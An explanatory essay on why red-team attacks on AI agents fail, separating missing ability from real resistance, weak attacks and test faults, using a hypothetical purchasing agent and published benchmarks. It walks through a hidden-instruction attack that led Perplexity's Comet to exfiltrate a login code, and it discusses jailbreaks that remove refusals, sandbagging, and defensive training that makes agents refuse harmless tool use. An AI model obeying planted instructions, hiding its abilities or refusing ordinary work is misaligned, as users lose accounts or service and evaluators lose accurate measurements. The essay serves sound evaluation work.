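# Interpreting failed red-team attacks when the AI system lacked the ability to carry them out

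## Why attacks fail, and what a passed safety test is used to claim

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it. The term comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought "red teams" playing the enemy. Cybersecurity professionals adopted it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to a 2025 post on AI testing by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." A red-team attack is a single deliberate attempt by testers to make an AI system do something harmful or forbidden.

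Many recent attacks target agents, AI systems that open web pages, fill in forms and send mail on a user's behalf. Agents have to read material written by strangers, who can put instructions in it. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) described an attack of this kind on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. (Both authors work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.) The attacker hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. The attack began when a user opened the page and clicked the button for a summary. Comet passed the page's text to its language model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment. It copied the user's email address from the Perplexity account page, asked Perplexity for a one-time login password, fetched that password from the user's open Gmail account, and posted both the address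 and the password as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

The attack succeeded only because the agent completed several steps in a row. If a less capable agent had obeyed the comment but couldn't navigate the mailbox, the attacker would not have got a password, and a tester would have recorded the attack as a failure.

Testers usually sum up a batch of attacks in an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the attacker fully achieves the goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of a probability that nobody observes directly, the probability that an attack succeeds when testers draw it from a stated range of goals and run it under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on the number of tries. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance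 of working at least once in 392 tries, and Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between a method given 392 tries per goal (89% success) and a rival given one (31%). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports the same effect with agents. The average success rate over five attack tasks rose from 57% to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. The rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, but a judge that is right 80% of the time on each gives them rates of 60% and 46%.

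Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent called Harbor for purchasing. Harbor reads suppliers' web pages, compares prices and prepares orders, and it has a login to the payments system. Testers hide instructions in copies of 200 supplier pages, telling Harbor to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's so that the next payment goes to the attacker. Harbor reads each page once. No account numbers change, and the test report gives an attack success rate of 0%.

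### Four explanations of the same zero

Any of the 200 attacks on Harbor may have failed for one of four reasons.

| What happens | Explanation | Entry in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor opens the payments system, cannot work out how to edit a supplier's record, and gives up | Missing ability | Failed |
| Harbor could change the number, but leaves the hidden text alone and finishes comparing prices | Resistance | Failed |
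| The hidden text is so crude that hardly any agent would act on it | Weak attack | Failed |
| Harbor's login to the test copy of the payments system has expired | Test setup | Failed |

A missing-ability failure is an attack that failed because the system could not do what was needed, whether or not it would have refused. Resistance is the system's tendency not to pursue an attacker's goal even when it could achieve that goal. An agent can both lack the ability to cause a harm and be resistant to causing it, but the results table does not record either property.

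Resistance and weak attacks are hard to tell apart because in both cases the agent reads the page and carries on with its work. Testing with stronger attacks can separate them. CAISI did this with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had held up well on AgentDojo, an open-source set of hijacking scenarios from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the users' tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The original result therefore showed resistance only to the old attacks. Missing ability also cannot account for most of the earlier failures, because the model could usually carry out the attacker's task when the attack was better worded.

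Attacks can also fail because of faults in the test setup, which are easier to overlook. CAISI's staff had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo's default scenarios before using them. WASP, a public benchmark of attacks on web agents, had a subtler fault. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one of its tasks has the agent post a fixed comment on a software issue. The agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the attack, so it may pass without ever encountering the attack. The fix was to make the comment depend on the description. *ceLLMate* (2025) instead attributes the low attack success rate on WASP to its static attacks, which newer models have learned to withstand. It is also possible that the agents weren't capable enough to carry out the attacks, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation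 is right. Scoring errors are setup faults too, because a successful attack is recorded as a failure if the judge misses it.

Obstacles outside the model deserve credit if they will also be there in real use. *ceLLMate* describes a layer of software that confines a browser agent to permitted actions. To test it, the researchers replaced the agent with 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' steps directly, as a fully hijacked and fully competent agent would. The layer blocked all 12. Neither clumsiness nor good training can explain that result, because the scripts don't make wrong clicks or refuse. Harbor's expired login deserves no credit, because the login will work on the purchasing desk.

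### Three claims that rest on a pass

After recording zero successful attacks, the company can claim that Harbor changed no bank details in this test, that Harbor is safe in its present use, or that later versions of Harbor will be safe. People easily move from one claim to the next, and CSET observes that they often treat an indicator of how a model might fail as a guarantee.

The claim about the test needs no explanation of the failures. It needs an accurate record, and any of the four reasons will do.

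A failed attack supports the claim about present use only if whatever made it fail will also be present at the purchasing desk. Missing ability can meet this condition, since an agent that cannot edit a supplier's record will not edit one for a thief. But the ability has to be missing from the system in use, with its real tools and any improvements its users add around it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance on one automated research test, with no change to the model itself, when an experimental scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act) replaced the standard one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

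Resistance also supports the claim about present use, if it holds against the attacks real thieves will send. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Two hundred attempts can therefore all fail against a model with a weakness that a larger group would find. If Harbor's attacks failed because they were weak, or because of a fault that exists only in the test, the absence of successful attacks does not support the claim about present use.

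A passed test supports a claim about later versions only if whatever made the attacks fail will survive the upgrade. Missing ability is about the least likely cause to survive, because developers upgrade agents so that they can do more. Once a version of Harbor can edit supplier records for the purchasing staff, it will be able to edit them for anyone whose instructions it follows. A pass that rested on missing ability therefore gives the company no evidence about what the abler version would do. Resistance may carry over, but retraining can alter it, so anyone who claims that it will carry over has to give a reason. The next version will not necessarily be worse. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did, and in the competition, more capable models did not consistently suffer more or fewer successful attacks.

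### The history of safety argued from low scores

The reasoning that makes Harbor look safe also appears in published safety research. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer could justify believing that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. One is inability, meaning that the system cannot cause the harm. The others rely on control measures that would prevent the harm, on the system's trustworthiness despite being capable of harm, and, for much more powerful systems, on the judgment of credible AI advisors.

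In practice, developers often argued that their models were safe because they lacked the ability to do harm, which was easy to argue for early models. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, calls this "safety-through-incompetence." Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. For example, a model that does badly on a biology quiz will hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

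Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, includes a version of this inference. The policy names capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A model needs stronger protections unless the company has determined that it is far enough below the thresholds. According to Anthropic, it released every model under the baseline protections until May 2025. Those protections included training to refuse dangerous requests, so Anthropic was not relying on inability alone, but it considered the baseline sufficient because the models' measured capability was low.

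The scores then rose faster than the tests' designers had planned for. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the Transformer article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year." A few months later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company "could not rule out" that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the stronger protections. The previous model had been far enough below the threshold to rule this out.

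In February 2026, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 stated that the model had roughly reached the scores at which the company could no longer simply rule out that it had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. The model had also saturated the company's cybersecurity tests, scoring too high for them to track further progress. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the research threshold, but on much softer evidence, mainly qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also singled out this reliance. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with powerful enough tooling. Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its policy around published reports that estimate the risk across all its deployed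 models. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

A high score on such a test removes a reason for thinking the model safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. Some critics question how good that reason was. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

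Safety claims based on capability tests openly rely on the system's inability to do harm. Claims based on red-team results can rely on it too without anyone noticing, because red-teaming is supposed to test how the system behaves under attack. If Harbor's 200 attacks failed because the system lacked the skill to carry them out, the company has measured capability and reported it as security, and the result will stop being valid, as the biology scores did.

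### Three tools for judging the test

To find out which explanation holds, testers have to review the attack records and check what the system can do when asked openly. Three tools from software testing and statistics can help them judge how far to trust the test itself.

Planted faults are faults that testers add on purpose, for instance by training a copy of Harbor to obey hidden instructions. If the sabotaged copy passes the test, a pass for the real Harbor is weak evidence that it is safe.

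Coverage is the share of the listed test requirements that a set of attacks has exercised. Harbor's list might include every place on a supplier's page where an outsider can write and every action the payments system allows. A set of 200 attacks that all target the bank account number would leave most of those actions untried.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a fault of a given size if the fault exists. Two hundred attacks would almost certainly expose a weakness that lets through half of all attacks, but would probably miss a weakness that lets through one in a thousand.

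## Finding the step at which each attack failed

Suppose the company runs a second, larger test of Harbor, with a working login and a full record of the pages Harbor opens, the actions it takes and the reasoning it writes in each run. Testers plant the bank-account instruction in 300 supplier pages. Again no account number changes, so the attack success rate is 0%.

This time the testers can see how far Harbor got in each run. In 30 runs it never reached the planted text. In 150 runs it reached the text but kept comparing prices. In the other 120 it began the attacker's task by opening the payments system but never completed the change.

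An attack of this kind has three stages. The agent has to meet the attacker's text (exposure), start on the attacker's goal (engagement) and achieve it (completion). An attack has to pass through all of them to succeed, so the overall rate is a product:

attack success rate = P(exposure) × P(engagement | exposure) × P(completion | engagement)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the share of attacks completed among those in which the agent engaged. For Harbor the product is 270/300 × 120/270 × 0/120, or 0.90 × 0.44 × 0. An agent that ignored all 270 texts would also score zero, even though Harbor acted for the attacker 120 times and that agent never did. Software testers who plant faults in a program similarly distinguish faults that change its internal state (weak mutation) from faults that also change its output (strong mutation).

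The last term can be very low even when an agent is fairly good at each step, because errors compound. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a ten-action task 35% of the time. At 98% per action, it will finish 82% of the time.

### Labelling the failed runs

Each failed run needs labels for both the stage at which it stopped and the cause. To find the stage, testers check the end state (did the account number change?), then look back for the last action that served the attacker, and then for when the planted text entered the agent's view. Identifying the cause takes more judgment because several causes can stop a run at the same stage.

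| Where the run stopped | What the record of a Harbor run contains | Causes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | Harbor never opens the part of the page that holds the text | Missing ability (it got lost); test setup (the page did not load) |
| Between exposure and engagement | The text is in Harbor's input, but all its later actions serve the price comparison | Resistance; weak attack |
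| Between engagement and completion | Harbor opens the payments system and stops without saving a change | Missing ability; late resistance; weak attack (unclear instructions); test setup (a time limit) |

If the record doesn't settle the cause, the label should be "unclear".

Two recent studies have rules that Harbor's testers could borrow. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate Android phones and used an AI judge to sort the ambiguous runs. The judge may count an agent as exposed only if the planted text came up, even if the agent opened the app that contains it. It may count an agent as engaged only if the agent took or attempted an action toward the harm, and reasoning about the harm doesn't count. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents will exploit known flaws in web applications on behalf of a malicious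 user. The researchers restored the application from a saved copy before every attempt. If the reset failed or the outcome was inconclusive, they marked the run as invalid rather than as a failed attack. Under that rule, Harbor would have excluded runs with an expired login from its results.

### WASP and "security by incompetence"

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, gave a name to the suspicion that agents pass security tests through clumsiness. Its tests run in a sandbox with working copies of the code-sharing site GitLab and the forum Reddit. In each test, a user asks the agent to do something easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker can post and comment, as any stranger on the site could, but can't alter the page's layout or anyone else's words.

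The researchers wrote 21 attacker goals and checked that each was achievable in the sandbox. The GitLab goals included deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner and sending an access token to the attacker's site. The Reddit goals included changing the email address on the user's account and sending a phishing message. The researchers tested each goal with two user requests and two ways of delivering the attacker's text, for 84 tests in total.

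Every run got two scores. For engagement, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. For completion, a program checked whether the website had ended up in the state the attacker wanted. The table gives the main results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Began the attacker's task | Completed it | Completed, of those begun |
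|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 14 of 72 (19%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 51.2% | 2.4% | 2 of 43 (5%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 3 of 42 (7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 1 of 19 (5%) |

All five agents had some defense. OpenAI had trained o1 to rank its user's instructions above text returned by a tool, and the others had a warning in their standing instructions against obeying web pages.

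Evtimov and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, scaffold and defense. Two had a completion rate of zero, so they would look equally secure by that measure alone. One, GPT-4o with the warning and a text-only view of the page, began the attacker's task in 14 of 84 tests and did what the user wanted in 87%. The other, GPT-4o-mini in a different scaffold, began the attacker's task in 45 tests and did what the user wanted in only 30%.

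Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the agents' own limits were the main obstacle to attackers, a situation they called "security by incompetence" in the published abstract. They had three pieces of evidence. First, they labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in 21 runs, one for each attacker goal. In nearly half of them, its first action after reading the attacker's text served the attacker's goal, but it then often got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even while its written reasoning was still directed at that goal. Second, none of the agents tested completed more than 21% of a standard set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites with no attack present. Third, o1, which had the best score on those tasks, also completed the most attacks.

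These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations have replaced them, so WASP's percentages no longer describe the agents a company would buy.

### How much incompetence explains

WASP's data give some reason to doubt the explanation even for the old models. The attack was delivered in two ways, with the whole instruction either in the page's visible text or inside the address of a link. With visible text, o1 began the attacker's task in 31 of 42 tests and completed it in 10. With the link, it began the task in 41 tests and completed it in only 4. The agent and the goals were the same, so missing ability can't be the whole reason why o1 completed about a third of the attacks it began with visible text but only about a tenth with the link.

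Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested without the warning, shows the same pattern more strongly. It began 34 of the 42 link attacks and completed none, but it completed 3 of the 11 visible-text attacks that it began. Evtimov and colleagues note that the Claude agents worked from screenshots, which may not show a long address in full, so the agent could follow the link without reading the attacker's next instruction. A tester who knew only that the agent began these attacks and didn't finish them would conclude that it lacked the ability, but the cause may have been the way the attack was delivered.

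Skill at ordinary tasks doesn't predict attack completion well either, if o1 is set aside. Without the warning, GPT-4o with the text-only view completed 19% of the ordinary tasks but only 1 of the 27 attacks it began. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 2% of the ordinary tasks and 5 of 49 attacks. With counts this small, the order could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that more capable agents finish more attacks. Ability also depends on the scaffold. CAISI's testers got the same Claude model to carry out attackers' tasks 81% of the time on AgentDojo, where an agent acts by writing function calls and doesn't have to find buttons on a screen.

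Weak attacks probably account for some of WASP's failures. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, object that people chose each WASP attack's page, position and wording by hand, and that each attack was tried only once. MUZZLE is an automated system that uses its failed attempts to revise the attack. It found 44 new attacks across four web applications. Because this figure is a count rather than a success rate, we can't use it to estimate how many of WASP's failed attacks would have succeeded with a more persistent attacker.

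In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated websites and tested agents on them against two attackers, with the same user tasks and the same number of tries. One attacker picked its attacks at random, while the other revised them based on earlier results. Against GPT-4o, the random attacker succeeded 25.4% of the time and the adaptive one 41.2%. The agent's abilities were the same in both conditions, so the 16-point difference comes from the quality of the attacks. Across all eight models, the average success rate rose less, from 15.2% to 20.4%.

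Some attacks that an agent starts but doesn't finish may also fail because the agent resists partway through. Huang and colleagues counted an agent as engaged when it clicked on a planted button or link, and they checked the state of the website to see whether the attack was completed. Agents clicked in 52.4% of the pop-up attacks, but only 17.1% of those attacks succeeded. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 69.2% and 8.0%. The researchers suggest that an agent may abandon the malicious path partway, though they didn't measure how often this happens. A third of the attackers' goals took at least ten actions, so errors could also explain much of the gap between engagement and completion.

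An agent that starts on the attacker's task and then returns to the user's may not be resisting the attack. GPT-4o sometimes did this in WASP's hand-labelled runs. Its scaffold kept no memory of earlier pages and repeated the user's request at every step, so the agent may have gone back because the attacker's text was no longer in view.

Attacks on newer models fail at an earlier stage. Huang and colleagues planted four types of content in web pages, including pop-ups and advertisements. GPT-4o engaged with between 46% and 89% of it, depending on the type. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of any type, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Yet when the attacker's instruction was part of the user's own request, both newer models carried it out more than 32% of the time. Since they could carry out a good share of the attackers' tasks, incompetence can't be the main reason the page attacks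 failed. Either the models resisted or the planted content was too weak to influence them. The completion stage hardly affects the result for these agents because so few runs reach it.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

Testers can describe Harbor's 300 runs with several rates, all of them arithmetically correct.

| Rate | Harbor's result | Effect of the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed, of all attacks | 0 of 300 (0%) | Hides all differences between the stages |
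| Attacks completed, of exposed runs | 0 of 270 (0%) | Removing the unexposed runs changes nothing |
| Runs without engagement, of all attacks | 180 of 300 (60%) | Gives credit for 30 texts that Harbor never met |
| Runs without engagement, of exposed runs | 150 of 270 (56%) | Covers only runs in which Harbor had a chance to resist |
| Runs with engagement, of all attacks | 120 of 300 (40%) | Depends partly on how well Harbor finds its way around a page |
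| Runs with engagement, of exposed runs | 120 of 270 (44%) | Isolates Harbor's response to the text |
| Attacks completed, of engaged runs | 0 of 120 (0%) | Points to the stage that stopped the remaining attacks |

A company that wanted to reassure its customers could report that Harbor withstood 100% of attacks, or that it took no step toward the attacker's goal in 60% of them. A critic could report that Harbor acted toward that goal in 44% of the runs where it encountered the attacker's text. The critic's figure is the most useful for judging resistance, and it will remain so if a later version of Harbor gets better at reaching the text. Harbor's engagement rate over all attacks, 40%, would rise with that improvement even if Harbor were no more likely to obey the text once it reached it.

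*MobileWorldSafety* excludes runs in which the agent never reached the planted text. Chen and colleagues set 142 tasks across 13 Android apps and gave each run one of five labels. "Executed" means the agent carried out the attack, and "partial" means it took some action toward it. "Defended" means it did the user's task but not the attacker's, and "stalled" means it did neither. The excluded runs are labeled "run failed". The attack success rate is the share of the remaining runs labeled executed or partial, so it is higher than a rate that counts only attacks carried out in full.

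Excluding runs in which the agent never reached the attack text matters most for weak agents. MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialized in operating screens, never reached the text in 53 of 142 tasks. Its published attack success rate, which excludes those tasks, is 40.4%, but it would be 25.4% over all 142. Gemini 3 Pro missed the text in only 12 tasks, and its rate would fall from 66.9% to 61.3%. The smaller model therefore looks 35.9 points safer over all tasks, but 26.5 points safer when only runs that reached the text are counted. The second comparison may still be biased in either direction because the two agents reached the text in different sets of tasks, and the 89 in which MAI-UI-8B reached it were probably easier.

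One could instead count only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task, on the grounds that the agent was evidently working in those runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate as a supplement to its main rate, which covers all 155 cases. The attacks are in "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Both models below ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

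| Model | Attack success, all cases | Attack success when the user's task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 12 of 27 (44.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 23 of 66 (34.8%) |

The choice of denominator reverses the order of the two models. Counting only runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task also discards many successful attacks. In a 60-case subset that Jin and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4, 23 attacks succeeded, but the agent fully completed the user's task in only 8 of those runs, so this method would exclude the other 15.

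An agent that fails at the user's task may still be able to carry out the attacker's. Chen and colleagues compared runs of Qwen3.5 with and without attacks. In most of the tasks where an attack derailed the model, it would have failed even without the attack. They suggest that an agent struggling with a complex request may follow an attacker's simple, explicit instruction as a way out. If Harbor's testers kept only the runs with a finished price comparison, they could discard many of the 120 runs in which Harbor turned from that work to the payments system.

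### Agents that fail at ordinary work

The user's task is still worth recording because it shows whether an agent was working. Yang and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents on 44 known flaws in web applications. They first exploited each flaw directly, then tried to exploit it with a script limited to the tools an agent would have, and finally had an agent try with the same tools. The tools are the obstacle if the script fails, and the agent is the obstacle if only the agent fails.

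The script succeeded on 40 of the 44 flaws. In repeated attempts, Claude Code and Codex each succeeded at least once on all 40 of those, and Grok Build succeeded on 38. Grok Build failed on the other two because it made malformed tool calls or abandoned them in tasks with many steps. None of the agents failed a case by refusing. Grok Build also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, 76% compared with 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex.

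Clumsiness therefore explains the whole difference between the agents, but that difference is only two cases. Grok Build succeeded on one of them when Yang and colleagues doubled the limits on tool calls, text and time, so its apparent lack of ability in that case was partly due to the original limits. The user was the attacker throughout, so the study measures how well agents carry out harmful requests and doesn't show whether they would obey hidden instructions.

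Training against attacks can leave an agent unable to work. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small models from the Llama and Mistral families on 97 harmless multi-step tasks, before and after defensive training. A training method called SecAlign raised the share of tasks that timed out from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral-7B, and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama-3-8B. The paper's summary compares 99% after training with 13% before it, but those figures come from different models. In nearly half the tasks, the trained models refused to use their tools at the first step, before they had received any outside text.

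Li and Zhao did not attack the agents during these tasks, so they didn't measure how secure the agents would have looked. But an agent that times out on 99% of ordinary tasks would presumably time out on an attacker's task as well. A tester who looked only at completed attacks would then give it an excellent score, which would be weak evidence that it resists attacks. On a separate set of difficult single prompts, the trained Llama model refused 26.7% of the attacks, compared with 82.7% for the untrained one. Both models are old and small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

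The testers should check whether Harbor finished comparing prices in the 150 runs where it had the planted text in view and didn't act on it. If it finished, either it resisted the attack or the attack was too weak to influence it. If it froze in most of those runs, they are poor evidence of resistance.

### How the labels go wrong

Exposure is hard to judge from a record. A human expert relabelled 76 ambiguous runs from *MobileWorldSafety* and agreed with the AI judge on 70. Chen and colleagues report that most of the six disagreements were about whether the agent had taken in the planted text. Replacing the judge's labels with the expert's would barely change the published rates, but a larger error of this kind would matter. Suppose that in 40 of Harbor's 150 "ignored" runs, the planted text was further down the page than Harbor ever scrolled. The number of exposed runs would drop from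 270 to 230, and engagement among them would rise from 44% to 52%.

Judges can also wrongly record engagement, for instance when an agent quotes the attacker's instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it. If Harbor's judge made this mistake in 15 more runs, the measured engagement rate among exposed runs would rise from 44% to 50%.

Testers can make the opposite mistake when they define engagement by a single event. In *ANGLER*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has an engagement rate of 0.0% for instructions planted in ordinary page content, but an attack success rate of 2.2%. The model must have reached the attacker's goal in a few runs without clicking the button or link that counted as engagement. The product formula fails on such data because it requires every completed attack to have passed through the earlier stages.

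Each refusal needs to be checked for whether it came after the agent encountered the attacker's text. An agent that declines to use its tools before then, like the trained models in *The Autonomy Tax*, is not resisting an attack, although a search of the records for refusals would find it. A check of the final state will miss harm that an agent causes and then undoes. For example, if Harbor changed an account number and restored it a minute later, a payment could go out in between. Huang and colleagues track such runs separately and treat them as near-misses.

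Having two people label the same runs independently will catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues did this for the 40 successful cases in their main setup, labeling each by how the agent carried out the attack. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even careful labelling won't explain why Harbor left 120 attempts unfinished. A run that ends in the payments system with nothing saved can look the same whether Harbor couldn't work out how to edit the record or abandoned the attacker's task. To tell these apart, the testers can openly ask Harbor to update a supplier's account number and count how often it succeeds. The share of successes is its competence rate for that task.

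## Checking whether the system could do the task if it tried

Harbor's testers now openly ask Harbor to do what the attacker wanted. Acting as a purchasing manager, they ask it 100 times, with different suppliers, to replace a supplier's bank account number with a new one. Harbor has the same tools and time limit as in the attacks. It makes the change correctly twice, so its competence rate is 2%.

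Harbor seems mostly unable to edit a supplier's record, but it may have the ability and the request may have failed to bring it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A system exhibits a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translation, a prompt telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French-English dictionary is not.

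On this definition, one working prompt shows that the system has the ability, but no number of failures can prove that it doesn't, because someone may later find a prompt that works. Failures are stronger evidence that the ability is absent when testers have put more effort into elicitation, which means trying to bring the ability out. Rewording the request to Harbor is elicitation, whereas giving it a manual for the payments system would add to what it can do.

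### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What the testers do | What a failure then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | An authorized user asks for the same actions | The hidden delivery of the instruction isn't the only obstacle. Refusal, poor prompting or a setup fault may be |
| Harmless twin | They set a task with similar steps and no harmful purpose | Refusal is unlikely to be the obstacle. Poor prompting, setup faults and sandbagging remain |
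| No refusal training | They give the harmful task to a version of the model that doesn't refuse | Open refusal isn't the obstacle. Poor prompting and sandbagging remain |
| Fine-tuning | They train the model on correct examples and test it on new ones | The ability is probably absent, if the training was competent and the model didn't resist it |

An open request is a fair comparison only if it matches the attack. In the attacked runs, Harbor was in the middle of comparing prices and had to take the new account number from a supplier's page. If the manager's request starts Harbor on the right screen of the payments system, the task is easier and the competence rate will be too high for the comparison. It is safest to start from the same page and keep the attacker's wording, with the manager as the sender.

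Evaluators also need to read the logs of the 98 failures, because an agent can fail a task it is able to do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists conflicts between the model, its scaffold and the test environment as a major source of underestimates of what agents can do. In one evaluation, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. Ambiguous tasks and rigid scoring also cause underestimates. If Harbor typed the account number with spaces and the scoring program expected none, a correct change would count as a failure.

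*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version. A 2% score from one wording in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence that Harbor can't do the job. The testers should try several wordings, choose the best on one set of suppliers, and measure it on another. If they tried 20 wordings 100 times each, and Harbor's true rate was 2% with all of them, the best would more likely than not score 5% or higher by luck.

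### Harmless twins in AgentHarm

An open request doesn't work well when the task is harmful whoever asks for it, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the system could have done the task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless counterpart. The benchmark has 110 basic harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and each requires between two and eight different tools. In one task, the user tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and email an order for a fake passport. In the harmless version, the agent has to find the UK consulate's website and email a report of a lost passport. Both involve a search, a web page and an email containing personal details. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

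Andriushchenko and colleagues scored ability and refusal separately. Fixed checks gave partial credit for each part of the task, such as sending the email to the right address. A language model judged whether the agent had refused, and it read all the agent's messages because some refusals came after several tool calls. The researchers could then compare the agent's score on the harmful tasks it hadn't refused with its score on the harmless twins.

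Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 13.5% on the harmful tasks when asked directly, but it refused 85.2% of the requests and scored 82% on the harmless twins. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a standard text designed to overcome refusals, it refused 16.7% and scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse. The low score without the jailbreak therefore came from refusal rather than incompetence. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse under the jailbreak and 89.9% on the twins. These models are now more than two years old, but the method doesn't depend on which models are tested.

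A gap like GPT-4o's can arise even when the model is able to do the harmful task. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the model sometimes accepted a harmful task and then did something benign instead, such as writing a tweet that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. The refusal judge may not count this as a refusal, and the fixed checks would mark it as poor work. The twins are also only approximate matches for the harmful tasks. Finding a consulate is probably easier than finding a forger, so an agent that succeeds at the twin may still be unable to do the harmful task. Failure at the twin is more informative, since an agent that can't find a consulate's address and write to it is very unlikely to be able to order a forged passport.

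Harbor hardly needs a separate harmless version of the task, because the manager's open request already is one. Changing a supplier's account number is ordinary purchasing work, and whether it is theft depends only on who owns the new account. The same holds for many attacks that hijack an agent, because the attacker uses actions that the agent's owner wants it to be able to perform.

### Removing refusals and training for the task

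A developer can also give the harmful task itself to a model that doesn't refuse, either a copy saved before refusal training or the finished model retrained to comply. This avoids the imperfect match between twins, but it requires access to such a copy or the ability to retrain the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop refusing, and refusals soon fell to almost zero. None of the models did better on the ability tests, including two that the researchers knew were hiding abilities, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had found that such training does recover hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies used training examples much closer to the tests. A model that fails after this training may therefore still have the ability, or the training may have damaged it.

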